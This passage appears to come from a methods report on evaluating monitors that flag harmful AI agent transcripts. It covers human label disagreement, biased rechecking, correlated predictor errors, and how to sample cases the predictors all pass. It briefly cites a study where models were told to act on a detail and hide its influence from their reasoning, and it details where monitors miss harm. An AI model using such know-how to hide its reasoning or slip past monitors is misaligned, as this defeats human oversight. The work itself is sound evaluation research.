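A second round of labelling can also help. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 language inference items and explained each label. They then judged all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without seeing who had written them. If a rater rejects their own earlier label, that label was probably a mistake. If the raters accept explanations for two different labels, the item probably has no settled answer.

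Raters can also mark the evidence they used. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73% highlighted substantially overlapping words, so they mostly noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. A clearer rule might resolve such a dispute, but more careful reading won't. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

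### How a judge can seem better than people

When people disagree about a case, a monitor's score needs to be compared with a human score. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* how easily that comparison can go wrong. They reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks on which earlier researchers had tested judges, and sorted the items by how closely the human raters agreed. In this report, "contested" refers to the items with the least agreement among human raters, and "disputed" still refers to cases where simple predictors disagree.

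| What people rated | Items | Raters per item | An item is contested if | Share contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | All three ratings differ | 3–12% |
| Messages describing code changes | 400 | 6 | Ratings span at least two points | 45–50% |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Fewer than three ratings match the median | 7% |

He and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. Earlier studies measured how well the judge agreed with the pooled human rating (the median or mean) and compared that with how well people agreed with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling evens out individual quirks and so makes the pooled rating easier to match than any one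 person's.

A fairer baseline holds out each rater in turn and compares them with the median of the others. On readability, the held-out raters reached an alpha of 0.40. People had previously scored 0.23, which made the judge Mistral Large seem better at 0.28. Over all items, held-out raters did better than the original study's best judge in all nine comparisons, although the readability gap could be due to chance.

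On some contested items the judges still seemed to win:

| Contested items | Judge and pooled rating | People with each other | Held-out person and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, how well they explain the reason for a change (200) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Java summaries, adequacy of content (23) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Python summaries, adequacy of content (68) | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

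For the messages, the held-out baseline removes most of GPT-4's lead, and the remaining 0.06 isn't statistically significant. For the summaries, GPT-4-turbo still leads by 0.43 in both languages.

#### Why the selection favours the judge

Choosing items because raters disagreed on them lowers those raters' measured agreement with each other. It doesn't lower the judge's agreement with them in the same way, because the judge's scores weren't used to choose the items. For example, if raters A, B and C each give every summary a 2, 3 or 4 at random, any two of them differ by 0.89 points on average. If we keep only the summaries on which A and B differ, their average difference rises to 1.33, while C still differs from each of them by 0.89. C then seems to agree with A and B better than they agree with each other, even though all three score at random.

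He and colleagues used two controls for this effect. The split-panel control needs at least six raters, so they applied it to the messages. Three raters decide which messages are contested, and the other three provide the human baseline and the pooled rating. GPT-4's lead was just 0.03, averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first three.

Each summary has only three raters, so the team treated one of them as the judge and counted a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. This human judge "beat" the other two raters by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo led those two raters by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so its lead is not evidence that it judges better than people.

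Five newer judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several agents) each matched the pooled ratings better than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. Even on summaries that all three raters had given the same content score, these judges reached an alpha of only 0.52–0.68.

To produce a single overall score, He and colleagues propose weighting each item according to how much closer the human ratings are to each other than to random ratings. In their five-point example, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get zero. When messages are rated on explaining the reason for a change, the contested half receives 17% of the total weight.

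#### What carries over to disputed cases

These strata come from human raters. Simple predictors, by contrast, vote before anyone labels a case, so the labels can't affect which cases are disputed, and the labellers don't suffer this penalty. The predictors do, and a later section covers systems whose own outputs select the test cases. The bias would return if the evaluator selected the disputed cases on which labellers disagreed and compared the monitor with those same labellers.

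The held-out baseline also applies to the disputed cases. If a held-out person matches the other labellers on 88% of them, a monitor that matches the labellers on 85% is close to human performance, and 100% isn't a realistic target. The weighting scheme is also compatible with testing on disputed cases, because predictors can disagree on a case that every reader labels the same way. Such cases are the most useful for testing a monitor.

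### Label disagreements that lean one way

A monitor and a careful labeller can disagree systematically. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's written reasoning when an irrelevant detail had swayed the model's answer. The detail, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices, came either as a casual aside or with an instruction to act on it and hide its influence.

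To check the monitor, a person labelled 120 cases without seeing its verdicts. Each combination of four tasks and two ways of delivering the detail had 15 cases, five that the monitor had flagged and ten that it had passed. The detail had changed the model's behaviour in every case, so the person judged only whether the reasoning showed its influence. The person and the monitor agreed on 106 cases, or 88.3%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the monitor reported an influence and the person did not.

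The monitor's lean towards flagging is probably real, because the person rejected 10 of its 40 flags (25%) and only 4 of its 80 passes (5%). A 10–4 split could easily be chance if the sample had equal numbers of flags and passes, but this one had twice as many passes. In most of the disagreements, the model's reasoning discussed the detail and then dismissed it, which the monitor tended to count as influence.

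Duzan and Stickland attribute the disagreements to ambiguous cases rather than a systematic error by the monitor. That may be right, since it is hard to classify a model that dismisses a detail in writing but changes its answer anyway. With only one labeller, though, we can't tell whether other people would agree with the person or the monitor. The disagreements could also matter more on some tasks than on others. On the coding task with a casual aside, the monitor flagged 93% of cases, but the person accepted only three of the five flags they checked. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the person would accept a flag, but when a monitor flags this many cases, its flags need more checking than the cases it passes.

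### Why rechecking only the conflicts biases the result

Rechecking only the labels that conflict with the monitor can bias an evaluation in the monitor's favour. Medical researchers call this selective rechecking discrepant analysis. In the 1990s, they used it to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia against an older, imperfect test such as a laboratory culture. When the two disagreed, they used a third test to decide which was right. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that this makes the new test look too good, even if the third test is perfect.

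The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows why with an example of 220 people. The new test and the old one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, run only on the other nine, shows that the new test was right on eight. Correcting the old test's results on those nine raises the agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 people nobody rechecked, and six of those seven had the disease. The new test actually detects 44 of 51 cases, or 86%, but the rate calculated from the corrected results is 45 of 46, or 98%.

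Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the score can't fall. The FDA notes that the score would improve even if a coin flip replaced the third test.

Defenders replied that the method's estimates of specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) were usually less biased than estimates that treated the culture result as correct. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, answered with a typical published example in which the overestimate was large enough to matter clinically. Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should not help decide who has the disease. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated that the bias is usually upward and depends on the accuracy of all three tests. The share of abnormal specimens also affects the bias, particularly in estimates of sensitivity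 (the medical term for recall) when that share is low, as it is for most monitors.

Each side is partly right, as the earlier example of M and N shows. The table gives the apparent error rates of M and N on the disputed cases if labellers mislabel 10% of those cases and a perfect recheck then corrects only the labels that conflict with the monitor.

| | M | N | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
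| True error rate | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Random label errors | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| Random label errors, conflicts rechecked | 22.5% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Labellers share M's cue | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Labellers share M's cue, conflicts rechecked | 15% | 15% | 0% |

If the labelling errors are random, rechecking the cases where the label and the monitor disagree brings both rates closer to the truth. If the labellers rely on the same cue as M, rechecking corrects N's score but leaves M's unchanged, and the two monitors appear equally good. The evaluator can't tell which situation applies without also checking cases where the label and the monitor agree.

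The FDA's remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the cases where M and the labels agree, using the best available method, and to weight the results. In 1,000 disputed cases where labellers rely on the same cue as M, M and the labels agree on 850 and are both wrong on 100 of these. Rechecking 100 of the 850 would find about 12 such errors. Each stands for 8.5 cases, so the weighted estimate would be about 102 hidden errors, close to the true 100.

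The practice is still in use. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested only the samples on which two respiratory tests disagreed, then used a two-out-of-three vote as the standard for both tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated conflicting results, but reported the findings separately and didn't use them to recalculate the test's performance.

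### A labelling procedure

The following procedure combines these precautions. No study has tested it as a whole on monitors.

1. Write the labelling rule and try it on a small random sample from every stratum. Clarify it where raters apply it differently, then fix it before the main round.
2. Mix the strata together in random order. Hide the predictors' votes and the monitor's verdict from the raters, and show them what the agent actually did as well as its own account.
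3. Have two people label each case independently as "harmful", "harmless" or "undecidable". Undecidable means that the rule supports either answer. Raters who merely lack information should ask for it.
4. Send every case on which the two disagree to a third person, and add more raters if the case remains contested. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) similarly notes that controversial items often need more raters than others.
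5. Have an expert with more time and fuller records recheck a random sample from every stratum, including cases on which the labellers and the monitor all agreed.
6. Report how many cases were undecidable, and calculate the monitor's error rate twice, counting its verdicts on them first as right and then as wrong.

Using a third labeller only when the first two disagree isn't discrepant analysis, because the monitor doesn't affect which cases get a third label. If each labeller is wrong on 10% of cases independently, the first two disagree on 18% and are both wrong on 1%. The final label is wrong on 2.8% of cases, the same as for a majority vote of three, but with only about 2.2 labels per case. Against these labels, M's apparent error rate would be 26.4% and N's 17.0%. This procedure wouldn't remove errors that the labellers share, so the expert recheck is necessary.

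The recheck has to include the agreed strata because their labels strongly affect the overall score. Under the sampling plan in the previous section, one wrong label among the agreed-harmless cases can shift that score about as much as ten wrong labels among the disputed cases.

The FDA guidance mentions the double calculation in step 6 as one option for unclear test results, though it may not suit every study. The same calculation also applies to unclear labels. If 80 of 1,000 disputed cases are undecidable and M is wrong on 230 of the rest, its error rate is between 23% and 31%. Dropping the 80 cases would give 25% and hide this uncertainty.

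On a fixed budget, using more raters per case means labelling fewer cases. The sampling plan has 437 labels for the disputed stratum. With one label per case and 10% random errors, the estimate of M's error rate there has a standard error of about 2 points but is 5 points too high. With two or three raters per case, the labels cover only about 200 cases, which raises the standard error to about 3 points but reduces the bias to 1.4 points.

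## Checking the cases on which every cheap predictor agrees

Even careful labels on the disputed cases give an evaluator no information about the other 92,000 transcripts in the invented pool. M misses 150 harmful transcripts among those 92,000, and 60 of these misses are among the 90,000 that all three simple predictors pass. An evaluator who measures only the disputed cases assumes that such misses are rare, or that every monitor in the comparison has about the same number of them.

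More labels on the disputed cases can't test this assumption. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for a search rule that selects documents for human review and sets the rest aside. Labeling every selected document doesn't reveal how many relevant ones the rule left out, because the same selected documents could come from a collection where the rest includes no relevant documents or thousands. The same argument applies to a panel that selects every transcript flagged by at least one predictor. The evaluator needs either labels from the agreed-harmless stratum or a good reason to think that the predictors rarely make the same mistake.

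### How often two readers miss the same case

Here a "reader" is anything that gives a verdict on a transcript, such as a simple predictor, a judge or a monitor. Suppose one reader misses a share p₁ of the harmful transcripts and another misses a share p₂. False agreement is the share that both miss. If their errors are independent, it is p₁p₂. The covariance of the errors is the amount by which the true share exceeds that product, and the correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

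false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two error rates also limit how far the errors can overlap:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit applies when the worse reader repeats every miss of the better one. The lower limit is above zero only for very inaccurate readers. For example, if a keyword list misses 70% of harmful transcripts and a length rule misses 60%, both must miss at least 30%. The share of the better reader's misses that the other reader exposes by disagreeing is

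exposed share = 1 − false agreement / min(p₁, p₂)

With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement can be anything from 0.5% if the errors are independent to 5% if they overlap completely. (It could be lower still if the readers tended to miss different cases.)

| Correlation r | Both readers miss | Better reader's misses exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
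| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

Even a modest correlation therefore hides many errors. At 0.3, the pair misses five times as many harmful transcripts together as independent readers would.

With three predictors, the pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all of them miss the same transcript. Suppose each predictor misses 20% of harmful transcripts and each pair misses 8% together, so every pairwise correlation is 0.25. All three together could miss anywhere from none to 8%, which is between 0 and 247 of the 3,090 harmful transcripts in the pool. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general result and, for 67 models from 21 providers, compared the actual rate of shared failure with the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard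 statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate is uncertain because there are only 17 such problems, but its 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4, so the prediction was too low.

The three predictors share little error in the invented pool. One or two of them miss each harmful disputed transcript, so on average a predictor misses between 16% and 29% of all harmful transcripts. If their errors were independent, all three would miss at most 74 harmful transcripts, but in the pool they all miss 90. Real predictors could easily share more error.

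### Shared errors in outputs and activation probes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, directly measured false agreement, where two predictors both classify a false claim as true. They asked 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, whether claims from five datasets were true. The claims included simple facts, popular misconceptions and statements about the sentiment of film reviews. For each model, they compared the probability it gave to answering "yes" with the output of a linear probe on its activations.

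Two models' outputs both accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many of the models answered "yes" too readily. When the team set the output thresholds to accept as many claims as the probes did, the figure fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. The formula shows where the remaining difference comes from:

| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent (p₁p₂) | 9.3% | 5.4% |
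| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the outputs because they made fewer errors overall. Their errors were as strongly correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison favours the probes, since the team trained them on labelled claims and used the outputs as they were. Even so, two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the claims that the better probe got wrong.

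Choosing models from different families helped little. With the same type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. The earlier recommendation to take a panel's small language model from a different developer than the monitor is still sensible because it takes no extra effort, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the two make the same mistake.

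*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error only slightly, so errors in the answer key were not the main cause.

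Running one small model several times doesn't solve the problem either. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

### A lower limit that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some exists. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so a reader that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever claim is false. If two readers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a lower limit on false agreement.

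Suppose two readers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true one. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one reader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That reader is consistent but wrong, and its answers can't be told apart from correct ones without labels.

With matched thresholds, the floor accounted for 30–78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for 5–77%. A reader that has learned to give opposite answers to opposite claims will rarely contradict itself, so its floor can be near zero even when it shares many errors. A useful upper limit also requires labels, because the verdicts would look the same if every claim that both readers accepted were false.

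An evaluator could adapt this idea to agent transcripts. For a run in which the agent deletes a file, the evaluator could write one version of the user's request that permits the deletion and another that forbids it, so that exactly one version is harmful. Step count and the tool rule don't depend on the request, so each must give both versions the same verdict. If they pass both, and the small language model does too, all three have missed a harmful transcript. Gorbett and colleagues tested the method only on written claims, and pairs like these would show that all three predictors can miss the same harmful transcript, but not how often this happens with real transcripts. If the rewritten request leaves it unclear whether the agent had permission, there is also no guarantee that exactly one version is harmful.

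### Judges that repeat a classifier's errors

Systems that work differently might be expected to make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Decider is Perplexity's open-weight model. Both models and three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek graded the same 5,003 items, each consisting of a text and one criterion, and the researchers compared all the verdicts with human labels.

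Seven of the nine item sets used graded scales. From each of these seven, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident, 84 in total. The three judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84, and 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

If the errors were independent, the judges would have repeated 50.3% of them. That baseline is so high because judges tend to make the same kinds of mistake, such as rating everything one level too low. To estimate it, the researchers counted how often the judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct answer as each error. The gap between 50.3% and 96.0% is agreement that the judges' general habits don't explain. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. The three inexpensive judges repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

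The 96.0% figure is extreme because it covers only Jev's most confident errors. Over all of Jev's errors, the excess above the baseline was 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and 9 points on the other. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable answers. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. A single label for such an item can be wrong or arbitrary (see the previous section). But disputed labels can't explain the repeated errors on items where all the raters agreed.

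These repeated errors greatly limit how much a second opinion can help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts a decision model's confident answers and sends the rest to a language-model judge. With the inexpensive judges, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points of accuracy, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. If an evaluator put Jev and a small language model in the same panel, many of Jev's confident errors would probably be among the cases on which the panel agrees. A length rule differs from Jev much more than a small language model does, but it also makes many errors.

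### Predictors that never read the answer

The same study includes two baselines that don't use the text being graded. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, guessing the same answer every time was right on 60.0% of items. The best of the three language-model judges was right on 54.6%, Jev on 48.6%, and Decider on 63.1%. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, the baseline used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer, and it was right on 68.1%. The judges and decision models scored between 65.0% and 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the baseline.

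The judges' ratings did rise and fall with the human ones to some extent, so they captured some of the difference between good and bad replies, which a constant guess can't do. Exact accuracy barely reflects this. The LFQA result is more worrying for someone choosing simple predictors, because several of them could all depend on who wrote the text. They would then agree on most cases and make the same mistake whenever a ChatGPT answer was bad or a Reddit answer was good.

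In the agreed-harmless stratum, one such baseline is a monitor that never raises an alarm. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, slightly higher than M's.

### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Two large studies from 2025 found that better models make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company, size and architecture.

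*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in 130 models. Its measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and subtracts the agreement that two models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. The paper compares each model only with models from other developers, so copying within a company can't explain the result.

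A later paper disputes how much of this similarity needs explaining. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models each get 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and they each get 45% wrong. If their errors are independent within each half, both models are wrong on 10.25% of all questions. Their overall error rate is 25%, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect 6.25% and conclude that the models have something in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a model that estimates the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.)

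Jo and colleagues also show why their result is hard to interpret. The only evidence that a question is difficult is that many models get it wrong, so an error that all the models share makes the question look difficult. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

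One way around this is to measure difficulty without models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used language inference items that 100 people had labelled, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of difficulty. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 of these items. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, their votes are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

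The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, 22 points lower than predicted for independent judges. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of that gap when Kohli sorted items by difficulty into three levels, and 13.5% with ten levels. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions. This is decent evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but the questions people disagree on aren't always the ones models get wrong.

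Kohli's figures also show how well disagreement among the judges predicts errors. The nine judges all gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of these labels (9%) were wrong. By subtraction, the majority was wrong on about 251 of the other 681 items (37%). The disputed items were about four times as likely to contain an error, but about a tenth of all errors were among the agreed items. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none of the errors would have been among the agreed items. The sample deliberately included many items that divide people, so these rates would probably be lower on ordinary data.

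An evaluator can decide whether to sample the agreed cases without knowing why the predictors share errors. A harmful transcript that every predictor labels harmless ends up in the agreed-harmless stratum whether the transcript is difficult for all of them or they all learned the same error. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because if some transcripts are difficult, replacing one predictor with another of similar ability will help little. The evaluator then needs a more capable reader or more information about what the agent did.

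### How much harm a clean sample can hide

In the earlier plan based on Neyman allocation, 508 of the 1,000 labels go to the agreed-harmless stratum. Suppose none of these 508 transcripts turns out to be harmful. This is quite likely, because at the true rate of 0.1% it would happen 60% of the time. The evaluator can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

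For a sample of 508 transcripts, the limit is 0.59%, or about 530 harmful transcripts among the 90,000. One harmful transcript in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.93%, or 840 transcripts.

If the true rate were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a sample of 508 would still contain no harmful transcript 8% of the time. The stratum would then hold 450 harmful transcripts. If M missed two-thirds of them, as it does in the original pool, it would have 300 misses there and 240 among the disputed cases, and its overall recall would be 82% instead of 87%. An evaluator who studied only the disputed cases would have examined fewer than half of M's misses.

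We also learn almost nothing from the sample about how well M finds this hidden harm, because it contains no harmful transcripts to test M on. If we treat the results in the other two strata as exact, M catches 2,670 of the 3,000 harmful transcripts there. The agreed-harmless stratum could contain up to 530 more, so M's overall recall could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that a low rate of missed documents does not guarantee high recall. For example, if 1% of all documents are relevant, proving that a search missed at most 0.5% of the collection shows only that it found at least half of the relevant ones.

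To rule out m or more harmful transcripts in a stratum of N, the evaluator must label about 3N/m transcripts and find none harmful. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions, even if the evaluator chooses each case after seeing the earlier labels. The table applies this formula to 90,000 transcripts.

| Hidden harmful transcripts to rule out | Rate | Labels needed | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 0.1% |
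|---|---|---|---|
| 900 or more | 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 450 or more | 0.5% | 598 | 55% |
| 180 or more | 0.2% | 1,497 | 22% |
| 90 or more | 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |

The last column matters when planning. The stratum contains 90 harmful transcripts, so an evaluator who labels 1,497 transcripts from it will probably find at least one harmful case, even though the true rate is only half the limit. Each such case is useful because it shows what the predictors overlooked, but the evaluator will then need more labels to prove the same limit.

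The evaluator should fix the sample size in advance and count every label, rather than draw a new sample when the first one contains a harmful case. If 0.59% of the cases in the pool were harmful, one sample of 508 would contain no harmful cases 5% of the time, but at least one of five such samples would contain none 23% of the time. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a similar mistake in legal document review, where lawyers need to find a target share of the relevant documents. Reviewers often re-estimate the share they have found after every batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target, so on average they fall short of it.

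The agreed-harmful stratum is much easier to check because nine in ten of its 2,000 transcripts are harmful, so labeling 100 would give about 90 harmful ones to test M on. M misses only 5% of the 1,800 harmful transcripts there, but that is 90 misses, more than in the agreed-harmless stratum.

### Searching beyond the random sample

Random sampling is the only way to get an upper limit without further assumptions, but an evaluator would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find ten of the 90 hidden ones. A targeted search can find ten with far fewer labels.

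Checking the monitor's own flags first takes the least labelling. M flags 150 of the agreed-harmless transcripts, and 30 of those are harmful. Labelling all 150 would prove that there are at least 30 harmful transcripts that every predictor missed, whereas labelling 150 agreed-harmless transcripts chosen at random would probably find none. Labelling M's flags would not find the 60 harmful transcripts that M also misses, so flags from other monitors are worth checking too.

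Another option is to start with the cases where the predictors only narrowly agreed. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had both accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold. This score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It separated false agreements from true claims with an AUROC of 0.77 for one type of probe and 0.71 for the other. In the top tenth of the ranking, 23% of the claims were false agreements, compared with 10% overall. A similar increase would be nearly useless in the invented pool, because it would raise the share of harmful transcripts only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

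Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect shared errors from both models' activations. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on but only about 0.65 on new datasets, and on some of them it did worse than chance for certain pairs of models. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both. A more accurate probe for truth reached 0.90 on the original datasets. The best way to find the errors of weak readers therefore seems to be to use a stronger reader rather than a special detector for shared errors.

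For the agreed-harmless stratum, this means running an expensive model, with a detailed prompt and full records of what the agent did, on as many transcripts as the budget allows. Suppose the model ranks all 90,000 transcripts and half of the 90 harmful ones are in the top 900. Labelling those 900 would find 45 harmful transcripts, while labelling 900 at random would find about one. The other 45 would be among the remaining 89,100. Since the more expensive judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, the evaluator can't assume that the stronger model has ranked most of the harmful transcripts near the top, and has to sample the low-ranked ones as well.

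Evaluators can also plant harmful transcripts of a kind that the predictors are likely to miss, such as the short run described earlier in which an agent only reads files and puts a password into its answer. With 100 of these, an evaluator could estimate M's recall on that kind of harm to within about ten points, which no affordable random sample would allow. But planted cases can't show how common the harm is, and they cover only the kinds of harm the evaluator thought of. Incident reports and user complaints can suggest other kinds.

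The evaluator should keep the results of these searches separate from the random sample. Adding 30 harmful transcripts found through M's flags to the 508 random ones would make it seem that more than 5% of the stratum is harmful. It would also inflate M's recall, because M had already caught all 30. The search shows that there are at least 30 hidden cases, and if the random sample contains none, there are probably fewer than 530.

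If the search finds a common type of harm, the evaluator can add a predictor for it before the next evaluation, so more of those cases become disputed. The strata for the current evaluation should stay as they are. Otherwise the evaluator could move every known miss out of the agreed stratum and then report that it contains none.

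## Comparing two monitors without letting the case selection decide

Choosing between two monitors takes far fewer labels than measuring each one, because only the difference between them matters and most transcripts contribute nothing to it. But the way the evaluator picks the cases could favour one of the monitors.

### The cases on which two monitors differ

A discordant case is one on which the two systems give different verdicts. If the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", exactly one of the two is right on each discordant case. On every other case both are right or both are wrong, so the case adds the same amount to each score. If only the first monitor is wrong on b cases and only the second is wrong on c cases, then over a pool of n cases

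second monitor's accuracy − first monitor's accuracy = (b − c) / n

In the invented pool, M is wrong on 2,000 of the disputed cases and N on 1,200. Suppose both are wrong on 900 of them. Then M alone is wrong on 1,100 and N alone on 300, which makes 1,400 discordant cases. M makes 800 more errors than N in 100,000 cases, a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

The evaluator can find all 1,400 discordant cases without any labels by running both monitors over the pool and comparing their verdicts. Labeling a random sample of these cases then gives an estimate of s, the share on which N is right. Because discordant cases make up 1.4% of the pool, the difference in accuracy is 0.014 × (2s − 1). The true value of s is 1,100/1,400, or 79%.

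| Where the labels go | Labels | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random sample for each monitor | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| One random sample for both | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| Disputed cases only | 200 | 0.23 |
| Discordant cases only | 200 | 0.08 |

A random sample would need about 21,000 labels to match the last row.

A case is disputed when the simple predictors disagree on it, and discordant when the two monitors being compared disagree on it. In the pool, M and N differ only on disputed cases, so labelling those gives the right answer. The third monitor from the first section differs from N only in its 800 extra false alarms on transcripts the predictors agree are harmless, so labelling only the disputed cases would miss the difference between them.

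| Pair | Discordant and disputed | Discordant and agreed harmless | Only the first is wrong | Only the second is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and N | 1,400 | 0 | 1,100 | 300 |
| N and the third monitor | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| M and the third monitor | 1,400 | 800 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Labels on the disputed cases can't separate N from the third monitor, but a handful on their 800 discordant cases would.

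This method can't show how good either monitor is. On the discordant cases, N scores 79% and M scores 21%, but these scores always add up to 100%. The method also leaves out another 1,180 transcripts in the pool that both monitors get wrong. Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so it's worth recording them separately. If only N flags a transcript, a "harmful" label adds one catch for N, and a "harmless" label adds one false alarm. The difference in catches can be calculated from the discordant cases alone, but converting it to a difference in recall requires an estimate of how many harmful transcripts the pool contains.

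Labelling only the conflicts gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the monitors, as long as the labels are accurate and the labellers don't know which monitor flagged the case. This works because, unlike in discrepant analysis, neither monitor's verdict serves as the reference.

### McNemar's test

A random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains about 14 discordant cases. Suppose M alone is wrong on 11 of them and N alone on 3. McNemar's test asks how often two equally accurate monitors would produce a split this uneven. If they were equally accurate, each discordant case would be like a coin toss, so the usual version calculates

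z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

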